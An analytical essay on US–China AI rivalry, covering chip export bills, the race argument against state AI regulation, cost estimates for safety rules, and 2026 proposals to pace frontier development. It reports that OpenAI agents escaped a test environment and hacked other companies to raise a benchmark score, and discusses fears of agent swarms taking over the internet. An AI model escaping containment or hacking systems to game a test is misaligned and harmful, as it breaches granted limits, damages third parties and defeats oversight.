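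Chinese officials seem to agree with Huang that cheap access to Nvidia chips would weaken Huawei, which is why they refused to allow it. Selling chips can make China dependent only if Beijing lets that happen. If Beijing approves imports only where Chinese chips fall short, American sales will help its AI companies without taking much business from Huawei. A supporter of sales could reply that Beijing became this wary because Washington had already cut off its chip supply once. That is probably part of the reason, but the 2014 plan suggests that Beijing would have wanted its own chips anyway.

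### The bills before Congress and who gains from them

In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2, despite objections from Sacks (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). By early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach it and two related bills to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

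| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad |
| Chip Security Act | Require exported AI chips to have location tracking or inventory monitoring |
| Match Act | Press allies to stop selling advanced chipmaking tools to China, and extend American controls to their companies if talks fail |

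As introduced, the AI Overwatch Act would also give Congress 30 days to block individual licences, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026).

A scandal helped these bills. In November Huang briefly lost his job after admitting to an affair with an executive at Megaspeed, a Nvidia customer in Singapore that American officials are investigating for smuggling chips to China. Officials say she had contact with a Chinese spy agency, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that Beijing calls the espionage allegations unfounded. Huang says he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips. The committee vote came ten months before the scandal, so the scandal explains the timing better than the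 policy.

Nvidia has the most obvious commercial interest in selling to China. Huang has estimated that the Chinese market could be worth $50 billion a year. In 2025 Nvidia successfully lobbied against a bill that would have given American customers first claim on its chips. Senator Jim Banks, who wrote the bill, says the company spent $5 million on the campaign. The New York Times reported that Sacks held stakes in 449 AI-related companies while he worked on AI policy, though he says ethics officials approved his position.

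Anthropic gains from denying chips to China, because it competes with Chinese developers and because American companies are short of chips too. Amazon says it cannot meet demand for computing power this year or next. The shortage also weakens the market-share argument for now, since Nvidia could sell the chips it sells to China to other buyers. Huawei also gains from denial, at least at home, while Chinese AI companies gain from sales. Knowing which companies benefit from a policy is therefore not enough to tell which country it helps.

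Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had objected that chip tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use its own software, which can report a chip's location. Congress had not voted on the final defence bill by 4 December.

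## The race argument against regulation in the United States

American technology companies cited China as a reason not to regulate them years before ChatGPT was released. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors, as Transformer recounts. His notes for the hearing also included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Since 2024, companies and officials have used the same argument about falling behind to oppose a California safety bill, and then state AI laws in general.

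### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general, who could have held them liable if a model under their direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Developers would also have had to be able to switch such a model off.

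The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a website against the bill, claiming it would "let China take the lead on AI development", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. In a letter to Wiener that August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote that Chinese companies were rapidly catching up and that this was "the worst time to be introducing unproven and arbitrary burdens".

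The firm was right that Chinese companies were catching up, since DeepSeek released R1 less than six months later. But no law like SB 1047 was in force at the time, so such regulation cannot have been the cause. The firm also listed China among the places developers might go to escape the bill, which is hard to believe because China has required security assessments for public generative AI services since 2023.

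Most of Andreessen Horowitz's letter raised other objections. The firm argued that the bill was vague, would apply to people who merely modified a large model, and favoured closed models over open ones. It made a fair point that fixed thresholds become outdated quickly, giving the example of 1990s export limits on supercomputers that would cover today's smartphones. Its claim that even young start-ups routinely spend over $100 million on training was weaker, because its evidence was that some had raised that much from investors. Fortune (2024) reported that opponents also feared the bill would leave AI in the hands of a few rich companies, though Google and IBM were among those opposing it. In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, a group of trade associations and think tanks told California not to follow Europe.

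Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main stated objection was that it covered too little. He said a law limited to the largest models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also mentioned the risk to innovation, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety policies and protects whistleblowers. If fear of China had been the decisive reason for the veto, R1 should have made him less willing to regulate. The comparison is imperfect, because SB 53 requires less of companies than SB 1047 would have.

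### The ten-year ban and what followed

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI arms race to China. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing that month, said that the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

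At the hearing, the senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, also said she wanted to win against China. Both parties accepted the race frame but disagreed about what it implied for the states.

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, played a key role in defeating it, according to WTOP News' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal after negotiations collapsed. Still, the vote shows that the China argument could not unite even the Republican majority.

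The administration and its allies kept trying. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) and *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) describe most of these attempts.

| Date | Attempt | What it would do | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Ban added to the defence bill | Stop states from enforcing AI laws | Failed |
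| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Set up a task force to sue states; withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" laws | Task force at work, but no court has endorsed the policy |
| March 2026 | White House framework | Ask Congress to bar states from regulating AI development | Not law |
| June 2026 | Draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Freeze state laws on AI development for three years, in return for federal rules | Opposed by state lawmakers of both parties |
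| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Bar new state rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting by developers | One of its two sponsors is rewriting it |

The stated aim of Trump's order was "global AI dominance". When the White House published its framework in March, David Sacks said that 50 different state regimes threatened to "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). Under the framework, states could still enforce general laws against fraud and decide where companies can put data centres, but they could not regulate how developers build AI or punish a developer because someone else used its model to break the law.

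Federal pressure has had some effect on state AI laws, even without a new federal statute. In February 2026 the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill by the Republican Doug Fiefia that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In May Colorado replaced its 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination with a narrower one, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. Federal pressure may not be the only cause, since Colorado's governor had said when he signed the original law that it might hamper innovation.

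*DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Justice Department supported xAI again in August, this time against a Minnesota law that bans AI tools for making fake nude images. A judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed. Its case rests on free speech, and the ban seems unlikely to help China in the AI race.

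Many state Republicans also want to keep their power to regulate AI. Texas has its own AI law, and the White House's framework might override parts of it. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the three-year freeze. In September, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to require safety testing and leave state laws alone, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026).

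The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with majorities from January of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the Democrat Lori Trahan may go ahead with a new version of the FRONTIER Act without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal law. Lau and colleagues think states may act faster than Congress anyway.

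### Who makes the argument, and what they gain

OpenAI cited China to support almost everything it asked for in its March 2025 submission on Trump's AI Action Plan. The publication Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China, with at least one in every policy proposal. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It wanted measures that would save it money or spare it lawsuits: faster construction of data centres, freedom to train models on copyrighted work, and relief from state laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government.

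Google also asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic, which is usually more supportive of regulation, called for removing barriers to rapid AI deployment and supported strengthening "America's dominance".

Meta has funded the American Edge Project, which ran television and Facebook advertisements in 2025 about the AI race with China. The group's chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead". The industry has also set up super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched one called Leading the Future, which raised more than $100 million before the midterms and opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta launched two more for state politics. Andreessen Horowitz has investments in nearly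 100 AI companies, so it stood to gain from the defeat of SB 1047 regardless of any effect on the race with China.

Some evidence suggests that the race argument is not always made sincerely. In 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. According to The New Yorker, one official concluded that Altman was just using the claim as a sales pitch.

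As in the dispute over chips, knowing who gains from the argument does not show whether it is true. The same applies to the critics' arguments. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation with close links to Anthropic, and Gilad Abiri, who wrote *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, teaches at Peking University. Dismissing Abiri's argument because of his employer would be a mistake, as would dismissing Andreessen Horowitz's because of its investments.

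What interest does justify is checking the factual claims more carefully, particularly when a company is the only source for them.

### Three premises

The argument against regulation works only if three assumptions that Abiri identified all hold: the lead lasts, rules slow development enough to matter, and speed makes a country safer. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* examines the evidence for each.

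Abiri's main evidence against a lasting American lead is how quickly China closed the gap in test scores. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, the American lead on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3. These figures exaggerate the change, because scores bunch together as the best models approach full marks. Still, DeepSeek's R1 model showed that the gap really had narrowed, even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power.

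But two years later American models are still ahead. A country that keeps making new advances can stay in the lead indefinitely, even if its rivals copy each one within months. Supporters of deregulation also don't need the lead to last if AI starts to speed up its own development, because a few months might then be enough. Abiri offers strong evidence that a burst of deregulation wouldn't win the race for good, but much weaker evidence that a few months wouldn't matter.

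The race argument assumes that rules slow AI development considerably, which Abiri confusingly calls the "low drag" assumption. He cites evidence that good rules do little harm or even help. A meta-analysis of 58 studies found that environmental regulation tends to encourage innovation. British financial firms that tested products in a supervised "sandbox" were authorised 40% faster than usual. IBM says that adopting data standards cut the time it needs to clear data for use in AI by more than half. The US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in the most recent period.

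Most of these examples compare one kind of regulation with another, or look at something a company did voluntarily. They show that governments can regulate well, but not that a regulated industry moves as fast as an unregulated one. A 9.9-month wait would be short for a drug, but it is longer than most estimates of the American lead in AI.

To show that China also regulates AI, Abiri notes that a mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, by about six months. The example is a good answer to people who imagine Chinese developers working without rules, and to Sacks's complaint about Biden's order. But it also counts against Abiri's argument, because it is evidence that a rule can delay a company by half a year. Abiri says most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, so the delay may have come mainly from the rules being new.

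He admits that badly designed rules do damage. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the 2008 crisis, raised banks' costs by over $50 billion a year and hurt small banks disproportionately.

Supporters of the race argument say that developing AI faster makes a country safer, because a country with the best weapons and intelligence can deter its enemies. Abiri replies that unregulated models would make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, help small groups build biological weapons after that, and eventually leave people with systems they can't control. Since rivals soon get similar models, the country that rushed ahead loses its advantage but still faces these dangers.

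This is the hardest premise to test, because nobody has seen a country win or lose such a race. It also depends on the rule. Even someone who thinks American leadership prevents wars has little reason to oppose testing whether a model helps terrorists make a virus, unless the test takes a very long time. Some safety rules could protect the lead directly. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to report how they secure unreleased model weights, which may help keep the weights from Chinese spies.

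### What would safety rules cost?

The blogger Scott Alexander tried to quantify the second premise in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He considered SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill. These measures would require the biggest companies to publish safety policies, test whether their models can do things like hack infrastructure or help make biological weapons, and report dangerous results.

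He began with two non-profit organisations that already test models, METR and Apollo Research, and guessed that their budgets were $5 million and $15 million a year. Allowing for higher salaries, he assumed a large company would spend $25 million on the same work. He expected GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most 0.1%. People at AI companies told him most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested multiplying by ten, which gives 1%. He added perhaps another 1% for outside audits and tracking the location of chips, which campaigners were likely to ask for next.

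Alexander put the American advantage in computing power at ten to one. If training costs 2% more, the same money buys a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best (10 ÷ 1.02) instead of ten times. He thought a tenfold advantage gave the United States a lead of one to two years. If each doubling of computing power adds the same amount of time, the extra 2% would shorten that lead by three to six days.

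The estimate of a few days depends on several guesses. The step from 0.1% to 1% is based on conversations with unnamed people who may have had particular bills in mind. The estimate also converts delay into money, which doesn't always work. A company can offset a 1% rise in costs by spending 1% more, but extra spending can't recover a month spent waiting for an audit.

The percentage would also be much higher for smaller developers. A $25 million testing bill is 0.1% of the cost of a $25 billion training run, but 25% of the cost of a $100 million run, the cost threshold in SB 1047. A small developer could presumably run cheaper tests, but the difference gives some support to Andreessen Horowitz's complaint about start-ups. Lawmakers seem to have noticed the problem, because the draft federal act of June 2026 applied its main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

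Alexander limits his conclusion to rules about catastrophic risks. He is much more worried about laws like Colorado's original one, which required yearly assessments from schools, hospitals and businesses that used AI to make decisions about people. Such a law would barely affect the training of frontier models, but it could discourage thousands of small organisations from using AI. If the race is about adoption, as many analysts of China think, that effect could matter more than anything in SB 53.

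Alexander also points out that chips matter far more to the race than safety rules. He cites an estimate that allowing large chip sales to China would shrink the American advantage in computing power from between ten and thirty times to about two. Sacks nonetheless favoured chip sales while opposing safety rules in the name of the race. Alexander takes this to mean that people like Sacks have not thought soberly about the race. This is a little unfair to Sacks, who defined winning as having the world run on American technology, but it is a good reply to anyone who thinks the goal is to reach AGI first.

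### Conflicting laws, rising costs and short leads

The best case against state regulation is that companies must follow many state laws that can conflict, which is a problem even if no single law is expensive. States introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). At a debate in Washington on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads the trade association that counted the bills, said that some online safety rules make companies verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Large companies can hire lawyers to handle such conflicts, but small ones may leave a state.

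Schruers's association estimates that overriding state laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion by 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

Conflicting state laws are a problem, but a strict national law would solve it as well as a lax one. At the same debate, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center proposed that Congress find the strongest state protections and match them. Trahan's approach would solve less of the problem, because companies would still face different rules in every state that went beyond the federal minimum. Fiefia objected to freezing state laws even for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". His worry is also reasonable for a ten-year ban, especially one that Congress proposed without federal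 rules to replace the state laws.

Costs may also grow. Alexander concedes that campaigners start with small requests and move on to larger ones, and the outside audits he expected later have already been proposed in Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the June draft would have required audits of the largest developers every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. But the cost of training frontier models has also been rising, so a fixed testing cost becomes a smaller share of the training cost.

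The remaining worry is that even small delays matter when leads are short. Kimi K3 was about four months behind the best American model when it came out, so a rule that delayed American developers by one month would use up about a quarter of that lead. Publishing a safety policy takes far less than a month of development time, and a company can keep training its next model while auditors examine the last one. Requiring government permission before each release could cause a delay of a month or more.

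The most prominent recent proposal to make companies obtain government clearance before releasing some frontier models came from the Trump administration. Officials considered it in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had raised fears about hacking, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared the idea to the FDA's review of drugs, and in June Trump signed an order on reviewing models. By then his administration had spent more than a year arguing that state rules much lighter than mandatory clearance could make America lose the race.

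## The September 2026 call to slow down and the Trump–Xi summit

On 28 July 2026, the month after Trump signed his order on reviewing new models, employees of the companies that build them published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It urged his government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Pacing, a more drastic measure than review, means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development.

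The letter's signatories, who included employees of Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, wanted the means to slow down AI development if it ever became necessary, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026). Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories by early August, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of the start-up Safe Superintelligence.

A week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, paused the company's model training and later said that the industry might have to pace development. In the prisoner's dilemma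 of the title, each party does better by carrying on whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone stopped. That would explain why employees who worried about speed appealed to the government instead of only asking their own employers to wait.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, he said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. Second, the Hugging Face incident alarmed him. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

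Amodei thought that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Now he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of continuous access as its employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
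2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The second step needs government help because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break competition law. Business Day reports that Amodei wanted narrow exemptions from that law.

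He also set a limit on the second step. "Pacing within democracies will be limited by the lead that US companies have", he wrote, in a passage that Qian quotes, because if they slowed by more than that, Chinese projects would pull ahead. He therefore wanted the lead to be as large as possible and called for tighter controls on chips, distillation and the theft of model weights. He wants to slow down, and he uses the argument about falling behind to limit the delay rather than to rule it out.

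### Support from rivals, refusal from Trump

Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would bring in embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also expressed support. Amodei wanted to slow the growth of AI capabilities. Musk, however, said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports.

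Trump answered within hours, during a trip to Ireland. He said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had made the same case four days before the essay, saying that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't.

Trump also had an argument against slowing down that did not depend on China. He said that "very negative forces" were warning of things that would not happen, and two days later called the concerns "a hoax" in a phone call with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). Someone who believes this has no reason to slow down even without a rival, so the race with China may not have determined his position.

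David Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company seeks rules to hold back newer competitors. He also suggested that AI companies feared lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. He wrote that if their unreleased models were frightening enough, they should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Trump asked when business leaders had ever called for rules that would drive them into bankruptcy. This was nearly the opposite of Sacks's accusation, and the two are hard to reconcile because strict rules are unlikely to both entrench Anthropic and ruin it.

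Sacks was right that no law forces a company to train its next model quickly. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so a reputation for safety had commercial value. But a company that slows alone loses customers and staff to competitors that don't, which is the problem Amodei wanted coordination to solve. He had also offered to let evaluators into Anthropic before other companies had to admit them, which makes it less likely that he was trying to burden rivals.

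Chinese state media objected for a different reason. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, calling the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". This is exaggerated, since Amodei proposed to slow American companies first. Still, he wanted to restrict China's chips to enlarge the American lead, and then ask China to cooperate. A Chinese official could reasonably see that as a request to accept second place.

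### How much slowing would cost

Amodei's limit assumes that China would continue at its own speed while America slowed. ChinaTalk questions this because Chinese companies owe part of their speed to American work. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind now but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States.

The estimate starts from Epoch AI's average gap of about seven months and from work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. IFP expects the 16-fold American advantage in compute to produce a lead of about 13 months by itself, and thinks distillation cuts that lead by about half, to 6.5 months. This is close to Epoch AI's measured gap, which modestly supports IFP's figure.

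ChinaTalk suspects that both numbers are too low. It would add about two months to the current gap to account for models that American companies have not yet released. It also thinks distillation is only part of the benefit of following, and prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider saves energy by staying close behind the leader. For instance, a Chinese company that waits a few months can buy the same training datasets for much less, or adopt a method that an American company has already shown to work.

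#### A limit on compute

If a 16-fold compute advantage gives the United States a 13-month lead, each of the four doublings in that advantage adds about three and a quarter months. Requiring American companies to train with half as much compute would reduce the advantage to eightfold and the lead it produces to just under 10 months.

The lead that remains after distillation depends on whether distillation takes a fixed number of months or a fixed share off it. If distillation always saves China 6.5 months, halving American compute would reduce the actual lead from 6.5 months to a little over three, and cutting compute by three-quarters would eliminate it. But a follower has less to copy when the leader is closer. If distillation always recovers half of the lead, halving compute would leave almost five months, and cutting it by three-quarters would leave about three. ChinaTalk likewise concludes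 that limits of this kind would remove a sizable part of the lead but probably not all of it.

These are one-time cuts. A fixed ceiling would be riskier because Chinese companies could keep adding chips under it, and the United States would lose about three more months of its lead each time they doubled their compute.

#### A six-month delay in releases

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, companies develop models as fast as before but hold each one back for an extra six months of safety testing. This may shorten the lead only slightly, even though the delay is nearly as long as the lead itself, because Chinese companies cannot learn from a model they can't use.

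In a hypothetical case, an American company finishes a model on 1 January and releases it immediately. A Chinese company that follows it closely matches it in mid-July. If the American company must wait until 1 July to release the model, the Chinese company has nothing new to copy before then and matches it the following mid-January. The public still sees a lead of 6.5 months, but inside the laboratories the American lead has grown to more than a year, because the American company has continued working on its next model.

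The protection runs out if the delay is much longer than six months. Without American help, the Chinese company would have reached the same level by about 1 February, 13 months after the American one. A nine-month delay would therefore leave a public lead of only four months, and a 13-month delay would leave none. A six-month delay barely reduces the lead because it is about as long as the time the Chinese company saves by following. Real companies mix copying with their own research, so the cutoff would be less sharp.

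#### The assumptions behind the estimates

| Assumption | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|
| Following American work saves China about 6.5 months | If it saves only two, a six-month release delay cuts the public lead from 6.5 months to 2.5 |
| Unreleased models stay secret | Chinese companies that steal the weights or methods gain from them while American customers wait |
| Each doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time | If AI does most AI research, extra compute may bring growing returns, and giving it up costs more |
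| China stays short of chips | Each doubling of Chinese compute removes about three months of the lead |
| Every leading American company takes part | A company that refuses gains customers, and its models give China something new to copy |

The first assumption is the least certain. There is little direct evidence of how much distillation helps, and American companies have recently made distillation harder, so delaying a release may deprive China of less than it would have a year ago. Some people also think Chinese companies are unusually good at getting more from each chip, which would make those companies less dependent on America. ChinaTalk doubts this, because companies with more compute can run more experiments and should find more of these efficiency improvements themselves. It acknowledges some important Chinese inventions but says American companies benefit from those too.

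A release delay might protect the lead, but ChinaTalk points out that it is not pacing, because capabilities continue to grow. It would give banks and hospitals time to prepare for a model that is good at hacking. It would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because those agents escaped during a test inside OpenAI. Musk's version of a slowdown has the same weakness. A release delay gives up the least ground in the race with China, but it also does the least to address Amodei's main worry, which is AI helping to build more powerful AI out of public view.

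American companies would lose some revenue under either policy. ChinaTalk argues that their customers would not necessarily turn to Chinese companies, though this may not reassure investors who expect constant growth.

### Getting further ahead first

Amodei hoped that a slowdown would buy a year or two, but by his own limit it could last only as long as the US lead over China, which is six or seven months. If ChinaTalk is right that China would slow down too, the United States could perhaps delay for longer, but probably not for more than about 13 months, which is barely within his range. A longer delay would require either an agreement with China or a larger US lead.

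Many people in Washington want a larger lead before any slowdown. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) itself called for a "commanding lead" by 2028. Qian argues that the lead may never be considered large enough, since nobody she asked could say how large it would need to be. Some ways of extending it would also defeat the purpose. She mentions advancing American AI through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, but this is the process that Amodei wants to slow.

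Slowing down also reduces the lead. If officials decided that 12 months was the minimum safe lead and waited until they had it, the first month of slowing would take them below the minimum. They would also need to decide how many months of the lead they were willing to lose.

Trump's statements support Qian. Trump believes the United States already leads by a year or more, and this has not persuaded him to slow down.

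A supporter of waiting can reply that a larger lead would allow more time, and that chip controls can enlarge it without making American AI more dangerous. Caution is also reasonable when the estimates are uncertain by several months and a mistake might be hard to reverse. These are good reasons to keep a reserve, but anyone who gives them should be able to say in advance how large the reserve must be and who will measure it, because otherwise waiting has the same effect as refusing outright.

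### The September summit

Xi Jinping arrived at the White House for a state visit 12 days after Amodei's essay. Chinese and US negotiators had discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before the visit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

In his opening remarks on 24 September, Xi said both countries had a responsibility to develop AI for good and keep it under human control. Financial Express' *US-China talks* reports that he still described healthy competition between the two economies as a race, in which each side tries to catch up with the other without winners and losers. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, afterwards rejected zero-sum thinking and the pursuit of "unilateral absolute advantage". This fits China's usual diplomatic language and also suits China as the country that is behind, since a promise not to seek an absolute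 advantage would restrict the leader more.

The governments set up a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and they undertook to create a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the White House called the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese government called it AI. The White House also announced that the two countries had agreed to use the American term, according to Yeni Şafak's *US and China reach $30B tariff consensus* (2026), but Beijing did not use it in its own announcement the next day.

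Neither text mentions slowing development. Around the time of the summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### What happened in November

Both governments had promised another exchange in the dialogue by the end of November. On 10 November Bessent said that Trump's next meeting with Xi, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share their methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

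Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent announced they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. But no written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

The Chinese account was more general. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. It also asks whether human involvement would require a commander to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. Nobody has said how either country would check the other's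 compliance.

Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers many more military operations but is much harder to define.

The leaders' conversation may have been the promised exchange, or officials may have met privately. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the AI dialogue, or any result from one, by early December. By contrast, the new US–China Board of Trade first met by video on 13 November, and China's commerce ministry announced the meeting within a week, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The two governments may find tariffs easier to discuss than AI.

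Trump sounded somewhat more open to rules after Shenzhen than he had in September. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations. He would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value", and he repeated his slogan with the new name: "whoever wins SI wins".

### A new name and a voluntary accord

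Trump had made that name official on 29 September, four days after the White House published the results of Xi's visit. His executive order directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" where the law allows. The government adopted the name before defining it. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the order called for a proposed federal definition within 60 days.

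The change in vocabulary makes the debate about the pace of AI development harder to follow, because some politicians want to ban superintelligence in the older, narrower sense. In late November Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for a ban on "artificial superintelligence". She clearly meant the narrower sense, but the official term "super intelligence" also covers software such as spam filters.

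On the same day as the order, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that companies should set up:

- technical controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, including whether they hack other systems
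- an internal team that checks those controls
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board

The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". According to its text, its measures might eventually become law. It doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single way of testing models. Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

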